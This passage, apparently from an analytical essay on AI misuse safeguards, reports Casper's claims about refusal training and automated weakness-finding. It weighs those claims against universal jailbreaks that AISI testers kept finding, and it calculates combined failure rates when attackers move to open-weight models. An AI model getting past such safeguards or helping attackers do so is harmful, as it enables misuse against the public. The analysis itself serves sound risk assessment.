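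Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers of closed models can already make them very secure against misuse, though not perfectly secure, if they use every available safeguard. He said the best refusal training uses more than a million hours of chip time to find weaknesses automatically and train against them. This use of automation supports the hope that safeguards can keep up, since developers can expand automated work much faster than they can hire experts.

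Casper also said that there is no known attack on the best combinations of safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the universal jailbreaks that AISI's testers kept finding. He may mean that no known method works consistently once monitoring and bans take effect. That would be compatible with AISI's results but less reassuring about fast cyberattacks.

He expects most of the serious threats to come from open-weight models and from closed models with weaker safeguards. If he is right, the best developer's progress is a poor measure of the total risk. Suppose this developer reaches the 0.3% failure rate in the break-even table, but 1% of attackers switch to an open-weight model that is half as useful to them and has no working safeguards. The combined effect equals a failure rate of about 0.8%. If the developer then halved its failure rate, the combined rate would fall only to about 0.65%.
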